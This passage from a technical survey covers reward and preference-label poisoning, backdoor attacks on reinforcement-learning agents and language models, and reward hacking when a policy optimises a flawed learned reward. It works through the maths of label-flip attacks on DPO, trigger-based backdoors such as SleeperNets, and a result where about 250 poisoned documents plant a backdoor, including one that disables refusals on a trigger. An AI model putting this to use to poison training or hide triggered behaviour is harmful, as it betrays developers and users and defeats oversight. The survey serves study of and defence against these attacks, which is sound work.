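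Xu and colleagues capped the largest single change and the sum of all changes, but not the number of changed rewards, so this is a total budget with a sup-norm limit and not strictly a fraction budget. They set both caps to what an attacker would need to reverse the signs of a random 30% of the rewards, which makes random reversal a natural comparison. The scores below come from datasets in the D4RL benchmark. "Medium" data comes from a mediocre policy, "medium-expert" adds an expert's data, and "medium-replay" is the stored training experience of a mediocre agent.

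| Dataset and algorithm | No attack | Policy contrast | Random 30% reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | −0.2 |
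| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 488.4 | 331.4 | 414.3 | 99.3 |

The policy contrast attack removed 32% of the total score, and random reversal removed 15%. Most of the loss from random reversal came from the last dataset. Without that dataset, the policy contrast attack removed 25% and random reversal 3.5%. A simpler attack adapted from the online setting did far more damage on the third dataset, cutting the score to 1.7, so the policy contrast attack is not the worst case for this budget.

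The Walker2d medium result shows that rewards can matter little in offline learning. With every reward reversed, the agent still keeps 83% of its score, probably because all the data comes from one mediocre policy and a pessimistic learner stays close to it. The choice of algorithm also matters. On the Hopper medium-expert data, AWAC did much better under the policy contrast attack than three other algorithms.

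### Triggered behaviour

All the attacks so far make the agent worse at its task, which a developer would notice in testing. A backdoor attack instead aims to make the agent behave normally until it sees a particular signal, called the trigger, and then take an action the attacker chose. The trigger might be a patch in a camera image or, for a language model, a phrase in the prompt. Since the trigger is absent from normal operation, the average return stays high.

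*TrojDRL* (2019) gave the first demonstration on deep reinforcement-learning agents, using six Atari games. The attacker put a small patch in the corner of some training images and rewarded the agent for taking the action the attacker wanted when the patch appeared. In one attack, this affected 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. In the game Breakout, the poisoned agent lost a life after an average of 24 consecutive images with the patch, while a normal agent lasted 723. Without the patch, the poisoned agent lasted 660 images and the normal one 613. An attacker who could alter only states and rewards, not the agent's actions, was almost as effective, making the agent lose a life after 26 images with the patch.

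*TrojDRL* used false rewards of a fixed size, which does not work in every task. If the attacker's chosen action would make a car crash, the agent may not learn to take it, because the reward lost afterwards may exceed the bonus. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) lets the attacker wait until an episode ends, estimate the later reward at stake at each step, and scale the false rewards to cancel it. The attacker also adjusts the reward at the preceding step to compensate, much as potential-based shaping does, so that the values of normal states do not change.

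Rathbun and colleagues tested this attack on six tasks, including simulated driving, bitcoin trading and two Atari games. In all six, the agent took the attacker's chosen action every time it saw the trigger, and it kept at least 96.5% of its normal return. A version of the earlier attack limited to states and rewards had success rates between 57% and 99.8%. They report poisoning less than 0.05% of the training data, and only 0.0006% in the trading task. However, the attack requires control of the training process, for instance through a compromised server.

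Under the bounds for Q-learning, a fraction this small does little harm, provided that most of the rewards for each state and action are genuine. If the trigger never occurs in normal data, this condition fails in triggered states, where all the rewards come from the attacker and a trimmed mean has no genuine rewards to use.

A cap on the size of each reward is more of an obstacle. With rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted future reward can approach 100, and the false reward needed to cancel it can be just as large. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that a victim who scans for outliers might detect this. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a developer could also clip rewards to their natural range. It presents attacks that stay within that range and still have guarantees of success, so range checks alone are not a sufficient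 defence.

Research from 2026 has moved towards attackers with less access. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, the attacker controls only part of what a robot senses and uses a printed pattern as the trigger. The attack worked better than earlier ones on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes an attacker who plants a backdoor through the agent's training simulator without altering any rewards, so the attack would count as zero against a budget on reward changes.

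## When a small error in a learned reward becomes a large one

If no reward is wrong by more than Δ, regret is at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, whether or not an attacker caused the errors. Developers who learn a reward from people rarely know such a Δ. They may know that their model of human behaviour is roughly right, or that their reward model has a low average error on test data, but neither fact limits the largest error in the learned reward.

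### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, so it needs a model of how people act on their goals. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, so better actions are more likely but mistakes sometimes happen. People also have biases that this model leaves out, such as underestimating inertia or overvaluing near-term rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate a human model has to be for the inferred reward to be accurate.

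Hong and colleagues study rewards that depend on unknown parameters $\theta$, such as the location of a goal. A person with true parameters $\theta^*$ acts according to a policy $\pi^*$. The learner assumes the person follows a different policy, $\tilde\pi$, and picks the parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make the observed actions most probable. Hong and colleagues measure the reward error by the squared distance $\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2$ rather than by regret, because developers may use the inferred reward in a new environment, and some environments amplify even small errors in it.

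They measure the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real policy, in two ways:

$$d^{\text{wc}} = \sup_{\theta}\,\sup_{s}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s;\theta)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s;\theta)\big), \qquad d^{\text{w}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim w^*}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

The worst-case divergence $d^{\text{wc}}$ is small only if the model is nearly right in every state and for every possible reward. The weighted divergence $d^{\text{w}}$ uses only the person's true reward and averages over the states the person visits, whose distribution is $w^*$.

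A learned reward can be badly wrong even when the worst-case divergence between the assumed model and the person is tiny. Hong and colleagues prove that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any finite set of observations and any ε above 0, there is a possible person whose worst-case divergence from the model is below ε but whose reward the learner infers with a large error. They put the squared error at more than half of the largest squared distance between any two parameter settings. That constant is slightly too high, because no setting is that far from $\tilde\theta$ if $\tilde\theta$ lies in the middle of the range, but the construction always achieves about a quarter.

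The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the observed actions:

1. It picks true parameters $\theta^*$ far from the $\tilde\theta$ that the learner will infer.
2. It lets the person act exactly as the model predicts for all other parameters.
3. At $\theta^*$, it places a narrow window around each observed action and raises the probability density there to the highest value found anywhere.
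4. It shrinks the windows until they hold almost no probability, which makes the divergence as small as desired.

The observed actions are now the person's most likely ones, so a learner with the correct model of the person's policy would infer $\theta^*$, but the learner with the assumed model still infers $\tilde\theta$.

In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and has a favourite number θ. If θ is close to 0, the person is a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny window around 1 than the model predicts. From a single observed choice, the number 1, the learner infers a favourite near 1. With a window $10^{-12}$ wide, the divergence is only about 0.006.

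However, this person would choose a number in the window only about 0.03% of the time. The observed choice is the most likely only in that every other window of the same width is less probable. Ten such choices in a row would have a probability of about $10^{-35}$, so a learner with more data would almost certainly see the person's ordinary behaviour. Hong and colleagues also consider the case unlikely in practice, since the observed actions may not represent what the person usually does.

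### When a better human model gives a better reward

Their positive result assumes that the policies are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some $c > 0$. The expected error is then at most proportional to the weighted divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\, d^{\text{w}}$$

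With unlimited data, this bound has a short proof. No model gives the person's actions a higher average log-probability than the person's own policy does, and the assumed model at $\theta^*$ falls short of that maximum by $d^{\text{w}}$. Moving from $\theta^*$ to $\tilde\theta$ can therefore raise the average log-probability by at most $d^{\text{w}}$. The assumed model's average log-probability peaks at $\tilde\theta$ and has curvature of at least $c$, so at $\theta^*$, a distance $x$ away, it is at least $cx^2/2$ lower. It follows that $cx^2/2 \le d^{\text{w}}$. This proof needs log-concavity only for the assumed model, which a designer can check. Hong and colleagues also assume it for the person's policy.

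For example, suppose the model assumes that a person's choices scatter around θ with a standard deviation of 1, which gives $c = 1$. If the choices really centre on a point 0.1 too high, the weighted divergence is 0.005 and the bound on the squared error is 0.01. The learner's estimate will be 0.1 too high, so its squared error equals the bound. Because the bound is on the squared error, the divergence has to fall by a factor of 100 to cut the error by a factor of 10.

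Strong log-concavity fails if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could have a low θ or a high one, and a slight error in the model can change which one the learner picks. The bound is also weak if θ barely affects behaviour, because $c$ is then close to zero.

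For particular biases, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence in terms of the size of the bias. If the person has false beliefs about the transition probabilities, with absolute errors that sum to at most $\Delta_P$ for any action, then

$$d^{\text{w}} \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and γ = 0.98, as in their grid experiments, the factor in front of $\Delta_P$ is 75,000. The formula shows that the divergence vanishes as the bias does, but it says little about biases of realistic size, so the evidence for those has to come from experiments.

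In the grid experiments, an agent could walk to a distant goal with an unknown reward or stop at a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1. It had to avoid lava, and 30% of its moves went in the wrong direction. The simulated people either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily. Across three layouts, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the weighted divergence. The result was similar in Lunar Lander, a game where the learner had to infer the position of a landing pad from players who misjudged the craft's acceleration or were still learning to fly.

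Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The reward error fell as the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-optimal play towards the imitation network, and no small error in the model produced a large error in the reward.

These results are encouraging for natural biases, but in each experiment the learner inferred only one number, the value of a goal or the position of a pad. With so few candidate rewards, the learner had few ways to get the reward badly wrong.

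### When many rewards explain the same behaviour

With no restriction on the candidate rewards, the guarantees are much weaker. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a wrong human model still leads to a reward with the right best policies, or with the right ranking of all policies. The answer depends on the assumed model:

- Boltzmann rationality gives the right best policies for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It gives the right ranking only if its one mistake is about how noisy the person is.
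- A model in which the person always acts optimally tolerates no error at all.
- None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in a learned reward with a STARC distance, which is 0 when two reward functions rank policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next. Skalse and Abate had earlier presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still lead to similar policies.

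The explanation uses potential-based shaping. A traveller can go straight to a destination or stop at a café on the way. Suppose one reward function gives 990 more than another for reaching the café and 1,000 less for leaving it. A traveller who discounts by 0.99 per step behaves identically under both, since $990 - 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 0$. A learner that assumes 0.98 values the café stop at $990 - 980 = 10$ more under the first function than under the second. Scaling up both numbers increases this difference without limit, until the two functions rank policies almost oppositely at 0.98. The traveller's behaviour does not reveal which function is true, so the learner's inferred reward will be about 0.5 or more away from one of them.

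Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem. On a slippery floor, an attempt to go right might lead right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, so its average is also 1. The two cannot be told apart from behaviour on the slippery floor, but on a dry floor, where every move goes straight, the second gives −1 for going right.

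Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous human model, including Boltzmann rationality, guarantees an accurate reward when the observed policy is slightly off. Two small rewards that point in opposite directions both lead to nearly random behaviour, so a tiny error in the observations can make one look like the other. Requiring all rewards to have the same fixed size does not help, because most of that size can come from shaping that affects no decisions.

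They object to Hong and colleagues' use of Euclidean distance, which treats small, opposite rewards like these as close. They also object to the assumption that only one reward fits the data. They call strong log-concavity opaque. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the first two points as limitations.

The two sets of results are consistent because they allow different candidate rewards. A learner that only has to locate a landing pad cannot infer a bonus of 990 followed by a penalty of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates may avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true reward is still among them. For human preferences in general, nobody has a short list of candidates that is sure to include the true reward.

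### Low average error and high regret

A reward model can also be accurate on nearly all of its data and still mislead a policy trained on its scores. Suppose a language model has 1,000 equally likely answers to a prompt. The reward model correctly scores 999 of them at 0.5 but scores the last one at 1 when its true reward is 0. Its mean error is 0.001, and its sup-norm error is 1. A policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the bad answer. It earns 0 when any other answer would have earned 0.5, and the reward model's mean error on the policy's answers is 1.

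The sup-norm bound still holds, but for a single step it only limits the regret to 2, which is more than anyone can lose here. The average error does not limit the regret at all unless the policy stays close to the data. To see how close, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model that produced the data, π the new policy, and $\varepsilon^2$ the mean squared error under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on the new policy's answers is at most

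$$\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is 1 if the policy has not changed and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that were rare in the data. For the policy that always gives the bad answer, $C$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001, so the bound is 1, equal to the error. For preference data, *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses a similar coefficient based on differences between rewards, since comparisons give information only about those differences.

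Choosing answers more cautiously cannot fully solve the problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that for any method of choosing answers, and any coverage level $C$ from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a case with regret of at least $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ relative to a good policy with coverage coefficient at most $C$. In the example, this bound is 0.25. The rare answer with a score of 1 might really be worth 1, in which case a policy that avoids it loses 0.5. If the score is wrong, a policy that chooses it loses 0.5. Choosing it half the time loses 0.25 in both cases, which is the best achievable worst case.

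Huang and colleagues study Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In the example, Best-of-N returns the bad answer whenever it is among the N. This happens 1% of the time with 10 draws, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000, so more computation makes the result worse. Huang and colleagues prove that Best-of-N can degrade this way once N passes a threshold. They also observed this decline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose with N and then fell.

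Low average error bounds regret if the data covers the right policies well, and which policies those are depends on the algorithm. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) distinguishes methods that need coverage of every policy training might reach from methods that need coverage of only one good policy. The second kind are usually pessimistic, meaning that they lower their reward estimates for answers the data covers poorly. In the example, a pessimistic method could avoid the rare answer and get 0.5. That would be a mistake if the rare answer were the best one. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) notes that a reward model trained only on poor behaviour may fail to recognise good behaviour.

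### What the KL penalty buys

The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the policy near the data. Moving all probability onto an answer that had a probability of 0.1% gives a KL divergence of $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The table shows the best policy in the example for three values of β, the weight of the penalty.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Probability of the bad answer | True reward |
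|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.16% | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 13% | 0.435 |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 96% | 0.022 |

A strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) protects the policy, but halving β to 0.05 destroys nearly all of the true reward. If the errors have a known maximum size, a limit on the KL divergence gives a guarantee, because no policy within 0.51 nats of the reference model can put more than 13% of its probability on any set of answers to which the reference model gives 0.1%.

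If the errors can be arbitrarily large, the guarantee may no longer hold. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Suppose this probability is $1/t^2$ for the learned reward. A policy can raise the probability of rewards above 10,000 from $10^{-8}$ to 0.001, which increases its average reward by at least 10 and its KL divergence from the original model by only about 0.01 nats. Using rewards above a million, it can get the same increase in reward with only 0.00015 nats. If these extreme rewards are errors, the policy can have an enormous learned reward and almost no KL divergence, yet be no better than the original model.

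Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without bound. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found score distributions that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best ones were so improbable that using one in 1% of answers would raise the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average score by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues think that independence probably fails in practice.

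Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) argue that a sup-norm budget does not fit realistic reward errors, because a reward can be wrong by any amount in states that people rarely visit. For example, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes while people drive normally. They instead require the learned and true rewards to have a positive correlation $r$ over the behaviour of a base policy. They call it reward hacking when optimising the learned reward earns less true reward than the base policy does.

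This can happen even when the learned and true rewards are highly correlated. If half of the 999 ordinary answers in the example were worth 0 instead of 0.5, and the model scored them correctly, the correlation would be 0.99. The policy that maximises the learned reward would still always give the bad answer.

Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee uses the χ² divergence, which equals $C - 1$ and so grows linearly with the coverage coefficient, while the KL divergence can grow only logarithmically. They apply it to occupancies, the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair, because slightly different actions can lead to very different states. The true reward improves if the gain in learned reward exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward under the base policy. In the modified example, always giving the bad answer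 gains 0.75 in learned reward, but this threshold is about 1, so the condition correctly gives no guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' result.

### Worst cases without an adversary

Many of these results show only that a harmful error exists, so they arguably prove little about errors that nobody is choosing. Human biases are not tailored to the actions that a learner happens to record, and the biases that Hong and colleagues tested did moderate harm. Skalse and Abate point out that under their definition, a single bad pair of reward functions rules out robustness, even if the learner would do well for most others. If the true reward belongs to some set of likely rewards with 99% probability, and the learner picks only from that set, then robustness within the set gives a guarantee with 99% probability.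 A reward of 990 for entering a café and −1,000 for leaving it would probably not be in the set.

But optimisation can have the same effect as an adversary. A policy that maximises a learned reward searches for high-scoring answers, and overestimation raises an answer's score. In the example of 1,000 answers, the policy would have found the error even if it had arisen by chance, whichever answer it affected. The search is not fully adversarial, because it ignores most underestimates. If the reward model had scored one ordinary answer at −0.5 instead of 0.5, the policy would have chosen another and lost nothing.

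The worst case matters more when optimising a reward than when inferring one. Fitting a reward to demonstrations selects the parameters that best explain the data, which does not favour harmful errors. But training a policy on the inferred reward favours whatever that reward overestimates.

Developers can also use worst-case results to identify which evidence is insufficient. A low test error does not show that a reward model is safe to optimise unless something limits how far the policy can move from the test data. Likewise, an accurate human model does not ensure that the inferred reward is accurate without a further condition, such as log-concavity or a restricted set of rewards. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when log-concavity does not hold could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

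## Corrupted preference labels

When a system learns from comparisons, an attacker can control which errors it learns by choosing which comparisons to falsify. The attacker can alter a preference label in fewer ways than a numerical reward, which changes both how to measure an attack and how much effort it takes.

### Why the budget is a count

If preference labels are either +1 or −1, each flip changes a label by 2. A sup-norm budget is then useless, because a limit below 2 rules out every flip and a limit of 2 lets the attacker flip every label. An attack with $K$ flips has an L1 norm of $2K$ and an L2 norm of $2\sqrt K$, so a budget in either norm limits the number of flips. An attacker may also add new pairs, which have no original labels to compare against, so the natural budget is the number of added pairs.

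Many papers report these counts as percentages of the dataset. The attacker's goal determines whether the percentage or the count better predicts success.

### What one flip does to training

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, work out the effect of a single flip on DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs. They assume a log-linear policy, which describes each prompt $s$ and answer $a$ by a fixed list of features $\psi(s,a)$, of length at most 1, and learns one weight per feature:

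$$\pi_\theta(a|s) \propto \exp\big(\psi(s,a)^\top\theta\big)$$

For pair $i$, let $\Delta\psi_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers, and let $o_i$ be +1 if the rater preferred the first answer and −1 otherwise. The numbers that make the probabilities sum to one cancel, so the DPO loss for the pair is

$$\ell_i(\theta) = -\log\sigma(o_i m_i), \qquad m_i = \beta\,\Delta\psi_i^\top(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

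and its gradient is $-o_i\beta\,\sigma(-o_i m_i)\,\Delta\psi_i$. Training moves against the gradient, so the pair pulls the weights towards the preferred answer. The strength of the pull, $\sigma(-o_i m_i)$, is the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite label.

After a flip, the pair pulls the other way with strength $\sigma(o_i m_i)$. If the model is 95% sure of the true label, the true label pulls with strength 0.05 and the flipped label pulls back with strength 0.95. If the model is undecided, both strengths are 0.5. They always add up to 1, so the flip changes the gradient by

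$$v_i = o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$$

whatever the weights are at the time. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of each flip before training starts.

The loss also includes a regularising term, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$, which holds the weights near those of the reference model. With this term, the gradient is zero at only one point, and training ends there. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at weights $\theta^\dagger$, where the gradient of the clean loss is $g^\dagger$. The set $F$ of flipped labels must then satisfy

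$$\sum_{i\in F} v_i = -g^\dagger$$

So each label comes with a fixed vector, and the attacker must pick vectors that add up to a given target. If the sum misses the target by ε, the trained weights are within $\varepsilon/m$ of $\theta^\dagger$, where $m$ measures how sharply the loss curves and is at least λ.

In a small example, each prompt is a harmful request with two possible answers, refuse and comply, and the only feature is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The reference model refuses half the time, $\beta = \lambda = 1$, and raters preferred the refusal in 90% of 10,000 pairs. The trained model then refuses 90% of the time. To bring this down to 50%, the attacker has to flip 4,000 of the 9,000 labels that favour refusal, which leaves 5,000 labels on each side. The formula gives the same number. At 50%, every pair pulls with strength 0.5, so the net pull is $0.5 \times (9{,}000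 - 1{,}000) = 4{,}000$, and each flip reduces it by 1.

### A lower bound on the number of flips

Each feature vector has a length of at most 1, so two of them differ by at most 2 and no flip can move the gradient by more than $2\beta$. The vectors in $F$ have to cover a distance of $\|g^\dagger\|$, which requires

$$|F| \ge \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\|g^\dagger\| = 20$, the attacker needs at least $20/0.2 = 100$ flips. In the refusal example, the bound is 2,000 flips, half the number actually needed, because the two answers' feature values differ by 1 rather than the maximum of 2.

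Numerical rewards give no such guarantee, since a single false reward can be as extreme as the attacker likes.

Lowering β is unlikely to give much protection. Yang and colleagues note that a smaller β weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed $g^\dagger$ takes more flips. But β also scales every clean pair's contribution to $g^\dagger$, so the two effects mostly cancel, apart from the regularising term.

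The bound of 100 assumes that all the vectors point in the same direction. If they do not, their sum is shorter and the attacker needs more of them. Let $B$ be the length of the longest $v_i$, and let the coherence μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. The squared length of a sum of $K$ vectors consists of $K$ squared lengths, each at most $B^2$, and $K(K-1)$ cross terms, each at most $\mu B^2$. No attack with $K$ flips can therefore come within ε of the target if

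$$(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon)^2 > B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$$

Yang and colleagues prove this certificate and a second one, $\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon > \sqrt K\,\|V\|_2$, where $V$ is the matrix with columns $v_i$ and $\|V\|_2$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

With the same numbers as before, $B = 0.2$ and an exact target, the coherence certificate guarantees that an attacker needs at least 100 flips if μ is 1, 194 if it is 0.263, and 10,000 if it is 0. Comparisons on varied subjects are therefore much harder to exploit than comparisons that all depend on the same quality. But μ is a maximum over all pairs of vectors, so two nearly identical comparisons anywhere in the dataset can push it close to 1 and reduce the guarantee to about 100 flips. Both certificates also rule out only one set of target weights. An attacker who would accept any model with a certain unwanted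 behavior has many targets to choose from, and a developer would have to exclude them all.

### Finding the flips on real data

Finding the smallest set of vectors with a given sum is computationally hard in general, and often no such set exists. Yang and colleagues propose two algorithms. The Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A) searches for the fewest flips but is practical only for small datasets. The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A) searches for a good set of flips within a fixed budget and works on larger datasets.

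BAL-A and BMP-A were tested on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using 768 features per answer from a small pretrained language model. In one test, the target was the result of flipping the labels on seven pairs chosen at random from 50. Both algorithms recovered all seven, BAL-A in 0.69 seconds and BMP-A in about 0.0001 seconds. After retraining, the L1 distance between the attacked policy and the clean one was 0.224. In the runs comparing policies trained on the recovered flips with policies trained on the planted flips, the distance was about 0.012.

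The researchers planted the flips themselves, so a successful attack was guaranteed to exist. The tests show that the algorithms can find an attack when one exists, but not that one exists for a target the attacker chooses. With 50 labels there are about $10^{15}$ possible sets of flips, but their sums are scattered through a 768-dimensional space, so an arbitrary target is unlikely to be near any of them. Flipping seven of the 50 labels also means corrupting 14% of the data.

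In a larger test with ten planted flips among 401 pairs, BMP-A found more of the flips in pairs selected for low coherence (0.263) than in randomly drawn pairs (coherence 0.807). Low coherence thus raises the minimum number of flips but makes a sparse attack easier to find if one exists. The retrained policies hardly depended on whether BMP-A had found the right flips, probably because different sets of flips can lead to similar policies. The simple bound $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ does not apply directly to these experiments because the feature vectors were longer than the theory assumes. With $\beta = 1$, a single flip moved the gradient by up to 3.47 instead of at most 2.

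The calculation applies only partly to the systems that developers train in practice. In a neural network, a flip's effect on the gradient has a similar formula but depends on the current weights, so the attacker can calculate it at the target but not for the whole course of training. Even if the flips' effects add up exactly as required, this guarantees only that the gradient vanishes at the target, and training may end somewhere else. In RLHF with a separate reward model that is linear in fixed features, each flip again has a fixed effect on the reward model's gradient. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) had already analysed the cheapest way to steer a reward model to a chosen target by flipping labels. How the distorted reward affects the policy depends on the second stage of training.

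### Adding pairs

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who adds their own preference pairs but leaves the existing labels unchanged. The attacker knows the environment and the learner completely, and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features.

For RLHF with a linear reward model, suppose the attacker wants the reward weights to be $\omega^\dagger$. An added pair helps most when the target model is neither certain nor undecided about it. If the target model is already sure of the false label, the pair hardly pulls at all. If the two answers barely differ under the target reward, the pair pulls mostly in irrelevant directions. When the target rewards of the two answers differ by $x$, the pair's useful contribution is

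$$\frac{x}{1+e^x}$$

which peaks at 0.28 for $x = 1.28$, where the target model gives the false label a probability of 78%. Nika and colleagues show that identical copies of such a pair are enough, and that the number of copies is the resistance of the clean data divided by 0.28, rounded up. The resistance is $\omega^{\dagger\top}\nabla L(\omega^\dagger)$, where $L$ is the clean loss, including its regularising term. It is a sum over the whole dataset, so if the clean pairs contradict the target, twice as many of them resist twice as much.

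In the refusal example, the attacker needs more added pairs than flipped labels, because a flip removes a true label as well as adding a false one. Making the model undecided takes 4,000 flips or 8,000 added pairs that favour compliance. Making it comply 90% of the time takes 8,000 flips or 80,000 added pairs. The attacker could reduce the 80,000 to about 63,000 by using answers that differ less clearly, so that each pair reaches the peak of 0.28. These counts all grow in proportion to the size of the clean dataset.

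Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that an attacker needs to add a number of pairs that grows linearly with the dataset. The theorems do not go that far. Linear growth appears in the upper bounds, which describe attacks that are sure to work, and a cleverer attack might need fewer pairs. For DPO there is also a lower bound,

$$2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\times 0.28}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2\right\rceil - \bar n$$

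where $\bar n$ is the number of clean pairs and $\epsilon'$ a tolerance. It falls as the dataset grows. With $\lambda = 1$, a distance of 10 between the target and reference weights, and almost no tolerance, it equals $360 - \bar n$, which gives no information about any dataset of more than 360 pairs. The usual DPO loss has no regularising term of this kind, and as λ goes to zero the bound is never above zero.

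The same problem affects the paper's comparison of the two training methods. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison than RLHF as the target moves away from the reference model. The conclusion rests on the DPO lower bound, so it holds only for a distant target or a small dataset. They consider this a mild restriction because real targets often differ greatly from the reference model.

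### Poisoning with a near-constant number of documents

Results from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, seem to contradict the idea that an attacker must corrupt more data as the dataset grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tried to plant a backdoor in models of different sizes. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words).

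The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The amount of clean text grew with model size, at the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Across the runs, the clean data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

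The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output after the trigger by more than 200. An increase of 50 is already noticeable. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

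Souly and colleagues then varied the conditions on Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They changed the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned examples the model had seen still predicted the attack's success much better than the share did. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same training batch, the attack needed more of them to succeed. They tentatively suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate update steps on poisoned data.

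They also tested fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. They repeated some of these experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo.

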